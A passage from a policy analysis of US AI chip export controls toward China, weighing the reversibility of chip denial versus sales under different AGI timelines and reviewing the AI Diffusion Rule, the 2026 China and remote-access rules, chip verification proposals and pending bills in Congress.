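Washington can rewrite its chip rules in a day, but it cannot fully undo the effects of either denial or diffusion. Chips already in China stay there, and they matter most in the first two or three years after the sale, so a mistaken sale is hardest to correct if AGI comes early. Mistaken denial is hardest to correct if AGI comes late, because the losses build up more slowly and last longer. Customers find other suppliers, programmers learn Huawei's software, and new Chinese factories keep running after the controls end.

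### Option value

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied decisions like whether to build on a wilderness. A government that preserves the land can still build on it later, but it can't restore the wilderness after building. If the government expects to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has an extra value beyond its expected benefits, called option value, because the government can act on what it learns. This is true even if the government isn't averse to risk. Henry showed that officials who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will choose irreversible actions too often.

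Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now has an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of $773, so the company should wait even though building now is profitable.

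The company in this example can easily wait because it loses only a year's sales by not building. With chips, the United States has no neutral way to wait for better forecasts. If it withholds chips in the meantime, it loses customers, and if it sells chips, it can't get those chips back.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock similarly argue that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI before deciding whether to regulate it, using measures that cost companies almost nothing. Chip denial doesn't meet that standard, but hiring more export inspectors would, since Washington needs them to enforce both bans and conditions on sales.

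### Switching after two years

The earlier payoff table assumes that the United States chooses a policy once and keeps it. Suppose instead that the United States learns after two years which window AGI will arrive in, and can then switch. Assume a probability of 0.5 for late AGI and 0.25 for each of the other two windows. The payoffs after a switch are illustrative, like those in the table.

| Policy | Early (25%) | Middle (25%) | Late (50%) | Expected value |
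|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, no switch | 6 | 8 | −4 | 1.5 |
| Denial, switching if AGI is late | 6 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Diffusion, no switch | −6 | −2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion, switching if AGI is early or middle | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Diffusion, noticing early AGI too late | −6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |

The ability to switch adds 3.5 points to either starting policy, so denial still leads diffusion by one point, as it did without switching. Its lead grows to 2.75 points if Washington recognises early AGI too late to act.

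Late recognition is the more realistic assumption. Two years from January 2027 is January 2029, when most of the early window has passed. A ban on chip sales then would not weaken new Chinese models until 2030, after the window had closed. It could limit how many copies of existing models China ran, but that alone would hardly raise the payoff from −6 to 1.

Denial's lead also depends on how much a later switch to diffusion would recover. If American companies returned to the Chinese market after two years and recovered a payoff of only 1 rather than 3, starting with denial would be worth 4, the same as starting with diffusion and switching in time.

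Being able to switch policies matters most to people with long timelines. Under the long distribution, which gives late AGI a 75% chance, diffusion led by 4.1 points when neither policy could change. When they can, it leads by about half a point, 4.6 to 4.05. If the US government would notice early AGI too late to switch, diffusion's value drops to 3.9, which puts denial slightly ahead. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s could therefore reasonably start with denial, provided they trusted the government to change course.

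The example is too optimistic about how much Washington will learn. Nobody is likely to know in January 2029 whether AGI will arrive in 2034 or 2037, and forecasters have recently moved their predicted dates by years, both earlier and later. If the evidence has only a 50% chance of settling the question, and Washington keeps its original policy when it doesn't, the expected benefit of switching falls by half.

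### How long a sold chip matters

AI chips rarely break. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% had to be replaced each year. The software writer Goedecke cites data on older GPUs, over 95% of which survived three years of heavy use. After six years, survival ranged from over 60% in the hottest positions to over 90% in the coolest.

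Chips go out of date much faster than they wear out. Epoch AI measured the time between a chip's release and its last known use to train one of the ten largest models at the time. For the five designs it could assess from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. The H200 dates from 2024, so by that median, one sold to China in January 2027 would have a little over a year left for training the largest models. But five designs are a small sample, and Chinese developers who can't buy anything newer will probably train on old chips for longer than American developers do.

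Each sale also becomes less important over time as the total supply of chips grows. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth assumed earlier, a shipment that makes up 1% of the world's AI compute today will make up less than 0.03% in three years. A sale in 2027 could make a difference to AGI in 2029 but almost none to AGI in 2035.

Old chips can still run models long after they stop being useful for training new ones. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, a design about eight years old, and ran it for a year. It could serve a model with 70 billion parameters, and by March 2026 its parts cost about $22,000, compared with $600,000 for eight of Nvidia's recent B200 chips. But the paper's figures imply that the eight B200s produce over 20 times as much text per second as the 128 V100s. Counting the whole system rather than just the GPUs, the old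 cluster produces only slightly more text per dollar of hardware, and it uses far more electricity.

Resale prices give conflicting evidence about the useful life of chips. Cao and colleagues found that by March 2026 the V100 had lost 99.4% of its launch price and one version of the A100 had lost 84.2%. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that the H100 has kept nearly 80% of its value and the A100 has kept most of its value. The figures may differ partly because they cover different versions of the A100, since Cao and colleagues list another version at three times the price of the first. The shortage of new chips in 2026 also makes old ones more valuable.

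These prices come mainly from markets where buyers can get new chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited power has good reason to replace working chips, because newer ones earn several times as much from the same electricity. China has plenty of electricity and too few chips, so data centres there have much less reason to replace working chips. American estimates of how long chips stay useful are therefore probably too short for those sold to China.

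### Customers who do not come back

When the United States restricts sales to particular Chinese companies, American suppliers lose other Chinese customers too. Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, reports that affected suppliers became 50 to 75% more likely to end relationships with any customer in China, including customers the controls didn't cover, and formed 60 to 68% fewer new ones. The blog attributes this partly to suppliers becoming more aware of the risk of future controls.

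In the study behind these figures, Crosignani and Silva found that the suppliers struggled to replace their Chinese customers and lost a total of $130 billion in market value. Nvidia has avoided such losses because demand elsewhere is booming, so the study is a better guide to ordinary times, or to what might happen to Nvidia if the boom ended. It also measures only what happens while controls are in force, so it doesn't show how many customers return after the controls end.

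Grain is a rare case in which a large embargo began and ended quickly. The United States stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980 and resumed them fifteen months later. American farmers had supplied about three-quarters of Soviet grain imports in 1978–79. In 1981–82 they supplied about a third, because the Soviet government had signed agreements with Argentina, Canada and others. American sales were still higher than before the embargo, since total Soviet imports had roughly tripled. Grain has no equivalent of CUDA to lock buyers in, so they can easily switch back to an American supplier. The lost market share therefore reflects Soviet distrust as well as habit, and distrust could keep Chinese buyers away from Nvidia even if its chips were better.

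The record since Washington reopened H200 sales in January 2026 also gives little reason to expect customers to return. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm IDC for the first half of the year. The 34% is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which showed almost no sales of data-centre chips to China, though IDC may be counting chips that reached buyers through other channels. Either way, Nvidia's share stayed far below the 95% that Huang says it had before the controls.

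That isn't a clean test of customer loyalty, because Beijing limited imports. If it lifted the limits, Nvidia might quickly win back many of its old customers, at least until Huawei could meet demand. The obstacle so far has been Beijing's policy, which a change in American rules doesn't remove.

Building chip factories in China would be harder to reverse than purchasing decisions. Dixit and Pindyck explain why an industry can survive after the conditions that created it end. Suppose a chip factory needs $3 billion a year in revenue to justify its construction but costs $1 billion a year to run. A company will build it if controls on foreign chips push expected revenue above $3 billion. If the controls end and revenue falls to $2 billion, the company will regret building the factory but keep it open, because revenue still exceeds running costs. Huawei's software has even lower running costs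 once programmers have learned it.

The irreversible harm from denial is only the part of this that denial added, probably an acceleration of a year or two. If that is right, switching to diffusion after two years of denial would recover most of what uninterrupted sales could have achieved. But that may not be much, because Beijing would probably have limited sales under either policy.

### Rules, statutes and promises

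Most American chip controls are regulations, which the Commerce Department can change without a vote in Congress. It has tightened and loosened them repeatedly since 2022. A statute is much harder to undo. Congress wrote the 1999 satellite controls into the annual defence act, so the president had no power to lift them. Congress restored that power in January 2013, and the new satellite rules took effect in 2014, about fifteen years after the old ones.

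Congress may soon do something similar with chips. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) named three bills likely to join this year's defence act: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the bills. Congress hasn't yet published the final text.

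An 18-month ban starting in January 2027 would end in mid-2028 if nobody extended it. An expiry date keeps more options open than a permanent ban, because Congress would have to reconsider the policy when more evidence about AGI was available. But bans often continue because nobody wants the blame for ending them. Lawfare describes the AI Overwatch Act as part of a struggle between Congress and the president over who controls export policy. A future president who wanted to sell the chips might first have to win that struggle with Congress.

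Legal permission to sell also isn't enough to restore trade. Nvidia has given up H200 sales to China although it could still apply for licences, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026). The American government, the Chinese government and the seller can each stop a sale, so a switch to diffusion can work only if all three agree.

Frequent changes in the rules make each later change less effective. Suppose a company would need five years to recover the cost of writing its software for American chips. If it thinks there is a 5% chance each year that Washington will cut it off, it will estimate a 77% chance of getting those five years. At 20% a year, that falls to 33%. A 20% yearly risk is realistic for a Chinese company, given how often the rules for China have changed. An offer of chips might still attract buyers who need computing power immediately,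 but it would do little to persuade them to depend on American technology.

Allies face the same problem. Chatham House calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and argues that it makes planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, which are key suppliers to the chip industry. It also links the growth of national AI projects to doubts about American reliability. This is an expert's judgement, and countries have other reasons to want their own AI. Still, the Dutch government restricts sales of ASML's machines to China partly because Washington asks it to, and it has less reason to do so if Washington might let China buy the finished chips a year later.

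These drawbacks make flexibility less valuable. In the switching example, buyers' distrust could easily lower the late payoff from 3 to 1, which would eliminate denial's lead.

### Renting instead of selling

The simplest way to make diffusion more reversible is to rent out computing power instead of selling the chips. A provider can cut off a renter almost at once, although it can't take back a model the renter has already trained.

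In the switching example, a complete and immediate cut-off could bring the payoff for early AGI back from −6 towards 1, even if Washington noticed the danger late. That would bring diffusion's value from 2.25 back up to 4 at most. Renting works best against a customer who needs computing power continuously, for example to run millions of AI agents, and worst against one who needs it for a single training run.

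The provider also has to know who its customers are, because a banned company can rent through an intermediary. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing capacity cloud providers supply to each customer. They rate these audits as new, moderately effective and fairly invasive. An audit could reveal that a small trading firm was renting enough chips to train a frontier model, but a careful customer could hide this by splitting its orders among several firms and providers.

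Renting appeals to Washington because it lets the US government cut off access later, but that also makes it less attractive to buyers. A Chinese developer that rents has no chips to fall back on if it is cut off, so it has a stronger reason to support Huawei than one that owns its chips.

### Checking where chips are

Location verification is meant to prevent chips sold to one country from being irreversibly diverted to another. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key built into the hardware. The server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 400 kilometres away. If a chip licensed for Kuala Lumpur replied that quickly to a server there, it couldn't be in Shenzhen.

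The method is nearly ready. Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version already works on the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own version for Blackwell chips. They put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers, a small amount for Nvidia. But the method only works once a data centre has installed and connected the chip, so it wouldn't detect a shipment that smugglers diverted on the way. Smugglers could also evade it by taking control of one of the servers, or by using unusually fast private lines to make a chip seem closer to a permitted site than it is.

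Physical checks could cover some of these gaps. In 2026, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China and showing inspectors dummy servers with real-looking labels. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which is too little time to bring them back from another country. They rate this highly effective, but embassies would need storage and trained staff, and the Bureau of Industry and Security is short of money for the checks it already does.

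The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and it is one of the three bills that Congress may add to the defence act. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the bill became law this month, companies could still export chips without verification for most of 2027.

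The semiconductor industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, that they could of course do it. This is Foster's account, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. But it fits with the product Nvidia is developing, so the claim of infeasibility looks weak. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, points out that trade associations also want proof that tracking works at global scale before anyone has to deploy it, which is impossible to provide.

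A better objection is that the bill might require too little. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the committee's version accepts any one of several mechanisms, and that its inspections are "periodic" rather than random. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee would also have accepted certificates from American-headquartered companies that kept control of their chips. That is sensible for a large cloud provider, but the law's effect would then depend heavily on which mechanism the Commerce Department chose.

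Even perfect location checks can't reverse a sale. With them, the US government can detect that a chip has moved and block further sales to its owner. They also don't help with licensed sales to China, because those chips are where they are supposed to be.

### Chips that need a licence to run

To reverse a sale, Washington would need a way to switch off the chips. Foster told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules preventing chips from starting up without a valid export licence. In a stricter version, the licence would expire after a set time or number of operations, and the chip would slow down or stop until the seller issued a new cryptographic code. Washington could then end a customer's access by refusing to renew the licence, much as a cloud provider can close an account.

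*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Burga, proposes a way to encourage companies to develop security features for AI chips. Customers in less trusted countries could import 200 H100-equivalent chips a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had certified features. Burga thinks location checks could begin almost immediately, while other mechanisms may need years of research to become secure. The proposal covers only allies and neutral countries. Burga considers it unsafe to rely on these features in China, since a determined government could probably defeat them once it had the chips.

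A separate security module could be ready sooner than a new chip design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a module for verifying location would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Work that began in January 2027 would finish in 2029 or 2030. Modules that could also enforce licences would probably take at least as long, so they would come too late for most of the early window but in time for the middle one. Fitting them to chips already abroad would require finding those chips and getting their owners to cooperate.

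Some buyers might welcome these modules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that many customers in countries under suspicion would like a way to prove they are keeping to their licence conditions. A data centre in Malaysia might accept the module if the alternative was no chips.

China is much less likely to accept hardware licences. Its regulators alleged that the H20 posed security risks because it had tracking and remote shut-down features, but Nvidia said the chip had neither. Nvidia also warned that hackers could exploit a built-in off switch. A real off switch would confirm Beijing's suspicions and give every Chinese company a good reason to prefer Huawei. Hardware licences could make sales to third countries safer, but in China they would remove much of the dependence on American chips that the sales are supposed to create.

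## How have tiered and capped export rules worked?

No mixed export regime has run at full scale long enough to show how well it works. The Trump administration dropped the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply. The January 2026 rule for China could have allowed hundreds of thousands of chips into the country, but only about 40,000 seem to have reached the mainland. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power is just over two weeks old, yet it has probably disrupted trade more than the other two.

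The AI Diffusion Rule rationed chips by country. The January 2026 rule limits China to older chips and caps its purchases at a fraction of American sales. The November 2026 rule depends partly on who uses a chip, regardless of where the chip is.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required companies to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. It had many exceptions, most of which depended on where the buyer had its headquarters.

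Buyers from the closest allies could use an exception to buy chips without a licence. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) counts 18 of these allies. They included Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, but only ten of the European Union's 27 members. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), explains that these buyers had to promise not to pass the chips to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training the largest models, without the bureau's permission. Officials would still normally refuse licences for China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

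All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates, received a quota. The rule set its limits in total processing performance, which the table below converts into H200s. The table's last column assumes that chips run at 40% of their maximum speed, which is typical of large training runs.

| Route for buyers in these countries | Limit in the rule | H200s | Time to train a model with 10²⁶ operations |
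|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million units per buyer per year | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Licences under the country quota | 790 million units for 2025–2027 | 50,000 | 2 months |
| Country quota after a security agreement with Washington | Up to 1,580 million units | 100,000 | 1 month |

Every country in this group had the same quota, so India, with 1.4 billion people, could import as many chips as Malta. A uniform quota makes more sense as a way to stop any one country from building a frontier training cluster than as a way to meet ordinary demand, because the size of such a cluster doesn't depend on the country's population.

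Companies that met security standards could avoid the country quotas by becoming approved data-centre operators. An operator from the United States or one of the 18 allies needed only one authorisation to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Operators from other countries could get approval for one country at a time, up to a limit of about 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to the White House.

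An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of two million H200s could put 140,000 of them in Malaysia, nearly three times Malaysia's quota. This allowance would grow with the company, while the quota stayed fixed. The rule therefore did more to ensure that American companies controlled most of the chips in Malaysia than to limit how many chips the country could host.

The rule also controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would normally refuse to let a company send these weights to users headquartered outside the allied group. The control exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open one. If it were in force today, it would protect a new model's weights for only a few months, because the best open model is about three months behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure.

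### Why the AI Diffusion Rule failed

The rule required a lot of paperwork. Licence applications had to include a purchase order or a similar contract, and an approved operator had to notify the bureau 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre. A company could easily accept that delay if it was still constructing the building, but not if it was moving chips into an existing one.

In April 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip industry's trade association, told the bureau that the rule was "poorly calibrated" and not informed by accurate data (SIA, 2025). It objected that the controls covered mainstream products regardless of their use, including consumer products and chips that companies had already installed abroad. SIA described the rule's legal scope fairly but exaggerated its practical effect. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, the rule had an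 almost worldwide exception for chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, as well as the exception for small orders.

Two European commissioners also objected on the day the rule came out, because it divided the EU's single market into countries with and without chip quotas. On May 13, 2025, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation and that giving dozens of countries "second-tier" status would have damaged relations with them.

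Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, which suggests another motive. The United States was negotiating a deal to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times the country's total quota for three years. American companies were to run most of those chips, so some could have been imported under the rule's provisions for approved operators. But about a fifth, or 100,000 chips a year, were reportedly for the Emirati company G42, and that was still twice the three-year quota.

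The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster writes that this left companies unsure whether parts that repeated older guidance still applied. The November 2026 rule removed most of the earlier rule but kept the worldwide reach of American controls over chips made abroad.

The rule's fate suggests that friendly governments and American companies will fight a worldwide quota. No quota was ever enforced, so nobody knows whether the limits would have kept chips out of China or driven buyers to Huawei.

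The quotas make the most sense if AGI arrives early. They ran only to the end of 2027, and because the world's AI compute was growing so quickly, a country at its fixed limit would soon have been unable to train a frontier model. If AGI arrives late, they look like a bad tradeoff, because the United States would have restricted friendly countries in the years when they were choosing a long-term supplier.

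### The January 2026 rule for China

Under the January 2026 rule, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if it scores below 21,000 units of processing performance, moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, and was on sale in the United States when the rule came out. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, just under the first limit, while Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000.

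Only chips exported from the United States qualify. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so a seller has to bring them to the United States, have a laboratory test a sample from each shipment, and then send them to China. Chips that go to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial, as do chips for a Chinese company's data centres abroad.

The volume cap limits a seller's exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50% of what it has shipped to American customers. The regulation measures this by processing performance, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary describes it as a share of the product shipped. The cap is looser than it sounds because it counts everything shipped since the chip first went on sale. A chip that sold well in America in 2024 can therefore be sold to China in large numbers in 2026, even if Americans have stopped buying it. If American customers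 had bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000, ten times the AI Diffusion Rule's quota for Poland.

The cap also applies to each product separately, so it doesn't limit China's total compute to half of America's or to any other share. Strong US sales of the AMD chip would create a further allowance for China.

The seller must also confirm that no military, weapons or blacklisted user will get the chips or remote access to them, and list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will send model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this requirement would stop a cloud customer from publishing an open-weight model, as many Chinese developers do. An American seller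 could hardly enforce that, because the customer only has to upload the weights to publish them.

The bureau estimated that the extra 100 applications a year would add 28.3 hours of work in total, or 17 minutes each. That is little more than the time needed to fill in the form and can't include collecting evidence about factory capacity, investigating a Chinese customer's own customers or arranging laboratory tests, so the true burden must be many times higher. For Nvidia, though, the cost of even a few thousand hours of work would be trivial compared with sales of $2.4 billion in a quarter.

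The bureau can disqualify a testing laboratory at any time and for any reason, and every seller that uses the laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it finds another one. The US government could therefore pause sales within days without rewriting the rule.

### The 25% charge and the chips delivered

The government collects its 25% share of the revenue through an import tariff, separate from the January rule, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The tariff is due when the chips enter the country for testing. A presidential proclamation of January 14, 2026 set it at 25% for a narrow class of chips that includes the H200, with exemptions for uses such as American data centres. If the tariff applied to the full value of Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October, it raised about $600 million.

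The charge makes chips more expensive but does not keep them from a dangerous buyer. A developer that badly needs chips will pay more, as the black-market prices described earlier show. The charge also gives the Treasury a reason to want more sales, which could make the government less willing to refuse them.

Grunewald's estimate of about 40,000 H200s on the mainland is the best available figure for deliveries. Roughly 600,000 more were held up in Hong Kong, but US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under US law those chips had already arrived too. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the $2.4 billion in those accounts would pay for only about 80,000 chips, so perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the sales.

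China's import limits held back sales far more than the American cap did. Mainland China received fewer chips than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed Malta to import. ByteDance's 10,000 chips would need nearly ten months to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. These chips have therefore probably had little effect on Chinese AI, although they would also help a company run its existing models.

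US licences also seem to have followed a different pattern from the published rule. Most of the chips the US licensed for Chinese companies reportedly had to stay outside the mainland, and the rule keeps a presumption of denial for such exports. Officials can grant licences despite that presumption, so these could be legal. But chips sent to third countries don't count towards the 50% cap, so much of the trade may have fallen outside the rule's main limit on quantity.

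The rule works better if AGI arrives late, because the chips help Chinese developers well before the United States gets most of the benefits of selling them. The performance ceiling reduces this early risk but doesn't remove it. As Nvidia's best chips improve and the ceiling stays fixed, the permitted chips also become less attractive to the customers the policy is meant to keep.

### Renting under the November 2026 rule

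Until November, Chinese companies could legally rent access to chips they couldn't buy, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The bureau confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule mostly keeps that principle and regulates the chips instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are for a data centre that will give a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer,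 the change of use itself requires a licence. Officials will review applications case by case.

The rule applies to foreign data centres in any country that serve companies headquartered in arms-embargoed nations, as *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) correctly reports. The summary of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a much narrower rule, referring to data centres in those nations. The rule creates a licence requirement, so officials can still approve a rental. The chairman of the House committee on China therefore overstated the rule when he welcomed it in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), declaring that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale" to China.

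The rule restricts training more effectively than deployment. Its threshold for a significant volume, about 760 H200s, is very low for training. A cluster of that size would need more than ten years to train a model using 10²⁶ operations. A developer can't easily get around the limit by renting in several places, because a large training run needs fast links between its chips, and the rule adds together data centres that share resources as a unified whole. But each copy of a finished model can run on its own, so a Chinese company that rented 750 H200s in each of 100 unconnected data centres would have 75,000 chips for serving users.

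There are two other gaps. First, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, because the bureau doesn't think they pose the same threat. But the same chips can train language models, so an inspector would have to check what the chips are computing, which is much harder than counting them. Second, Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. An export licence requirement doesn't cover those chips because they never leave the country.

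Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a licence. The licence must be granted by then, so a slow review could interrupt a service that was legal when it began. The stated penalty is "future export restrictions", which would badly hurt an operator that plans to expand. But an operator that already has all the chips it wants might keep its Chinese customers without a licence.

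Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals significant but contestable, so companies may challenge them. The rule is already in force, but the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

### Five countries with a new licence requirement

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules.

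Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the shipments are reported. Stan writes that the reports are monthly, and Morrison Foerster specifies that the sender files them. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. The AI Diffusion Rule also favoured American operators, so the two administrations agree on this point more than their rhetoric suggests.

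Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have foreign factories make their chips. Factories must generally presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip, and designers in countries that face a licence requirement now have fewer ways to prove otherwise. This is a sensible response to TSMC unknowingly supplying Huawei.

The early effects have gone beyond what the rule requires. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Super Micro have told customers in the four South-East Asian countries that they can't ship servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects, though a licence requirement alone doesn't force them to. Companies seem to be avoiding the whole region until they know which licences the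 bureau will grant. American suppliers reacted similarly to earlier controls, dropping even Chinese customers who weren't restricted.

These reports are from the first two weeks, and nobody has yet measured how much computing power Chinese developers have lost. Some of the disruption could end quickly if the bureau approved licences for well-known local companies, or become permanent if operators sold their chips to buyers elsewhere.

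The host countries have reacted cautiously. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore is reviewing the controls. Singapore has little reason to confront Washington, which could tighten its access further. But in less than two years Washington has announced a quota for Singapore and its neighbours, withdrawn it and replaced it with a licence requirement, which gives them a good reason to want a second supplier.

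Of the three regimes, the November rule is the best if AGI comes early, because cutting off renters works almost at once. If operators comply by February, Chinese developers will have to shrink or postpone training runs planned for 2027. Case-by-case review also lets Washington loosen the policy later without writing a new rule. If AGI comes late, the main drawback will be lost trust among buyers in South-East Asia, where Huawei hopes to sell.

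### Exporting whole AI systems

The Trump administration promoted exports while tightening some controls. In July 2025, the president ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Under the order, a group of companies proposes a complete package of chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications in fields such as healthcare or farming for a foreign market. In its proposal, the group names the target countries, explains who will build, own and operate the data centres, and lists the federal support it wants. If officials select the package, it can receive diplomatic help and government finance, including loans, guarantees and insurance against political risk.

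Selection of a package doesn't replace an export licence. A package for Indonesia or Brazil now has to satisfy the November rule, which favours data centres run by American companies. An Indonesian-owned data centre needs a licence for its chips, while an American-owned one in Jakarta doesn't. This undercuts Michael Kratsios's offer to partner countries that the infrastructure would be theirs. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it is committed to the global adoption of American technology for legitimate purposes, but the exemption shows that it trusts American operators more than local ones.

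Preparing a bid is also easier for large companies. A small firm that makes only medical software would have to find partners that supply chips, cloud services and models before it could apply. The programme may therefore help companies that would have won foreign customers anyway.

It will be hard to measure whether the programme raises exports, because while chips are scarce, a subsidised sale to Brazil mostly takes them from another buyer. The subsidy could still influence which countries build on American technology, and it would raise total sales more once supply caught up with demand.

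The programme is more useful if AGI comes late, because its main benefits are lock-in and influence over standards. It does little harm if AGI comes early, as long as the chips go to trustworthy hosts and American developers still have enough of them. Congress and the president could also end the subsidies quickly.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would turn parts of this changing policy into law. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, which explains the rush to attach some of them to the defence act. The descriptions here are based on the bills' texts from before any were attached.

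| Bill | Main change | Likely first effect on Chinese AI | Window it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Temporary ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, and congressional review of licences for other advanced chips | 1–2 years | Early |
| Remote Access Security Act | Explicit power to control remote access | Months after Commerce writes a rule | Early |
| MATCH Act | Pressure on allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment | About 5 years | Middle |

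The AI Overwatch Act, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026, would give Congress 30 days to review a licence for advanced chips before the chips could be sold to China. The procedure resembles the one for large arms sales, which Congress can block by passing a resolution of disapproval, subject to a presidential veto. Congress has never stopped an arms sale in this way, so review would probably delay chip sales and embarrass the administration more often than it blocked sales. The bill's temporary ban on Blackwell-class chips would be more effective, but officials already presume that licences for those chips will be denied, so the ban's main effect would be to stop the president from changing that policy.

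The Remote Access Security Act passed the House in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would amend the main export control law so that the Commerce Department could regulate remote access to controlled technology without having to treat a rental as a change in how someone uses an exported chip. That would give the November rule a firmer legal basis. It could also close the gap that lets Chinese companies use data centres inside the United States. The act would not require the department to restrict access, so a government that came to expect AGI late could leave the power unused.

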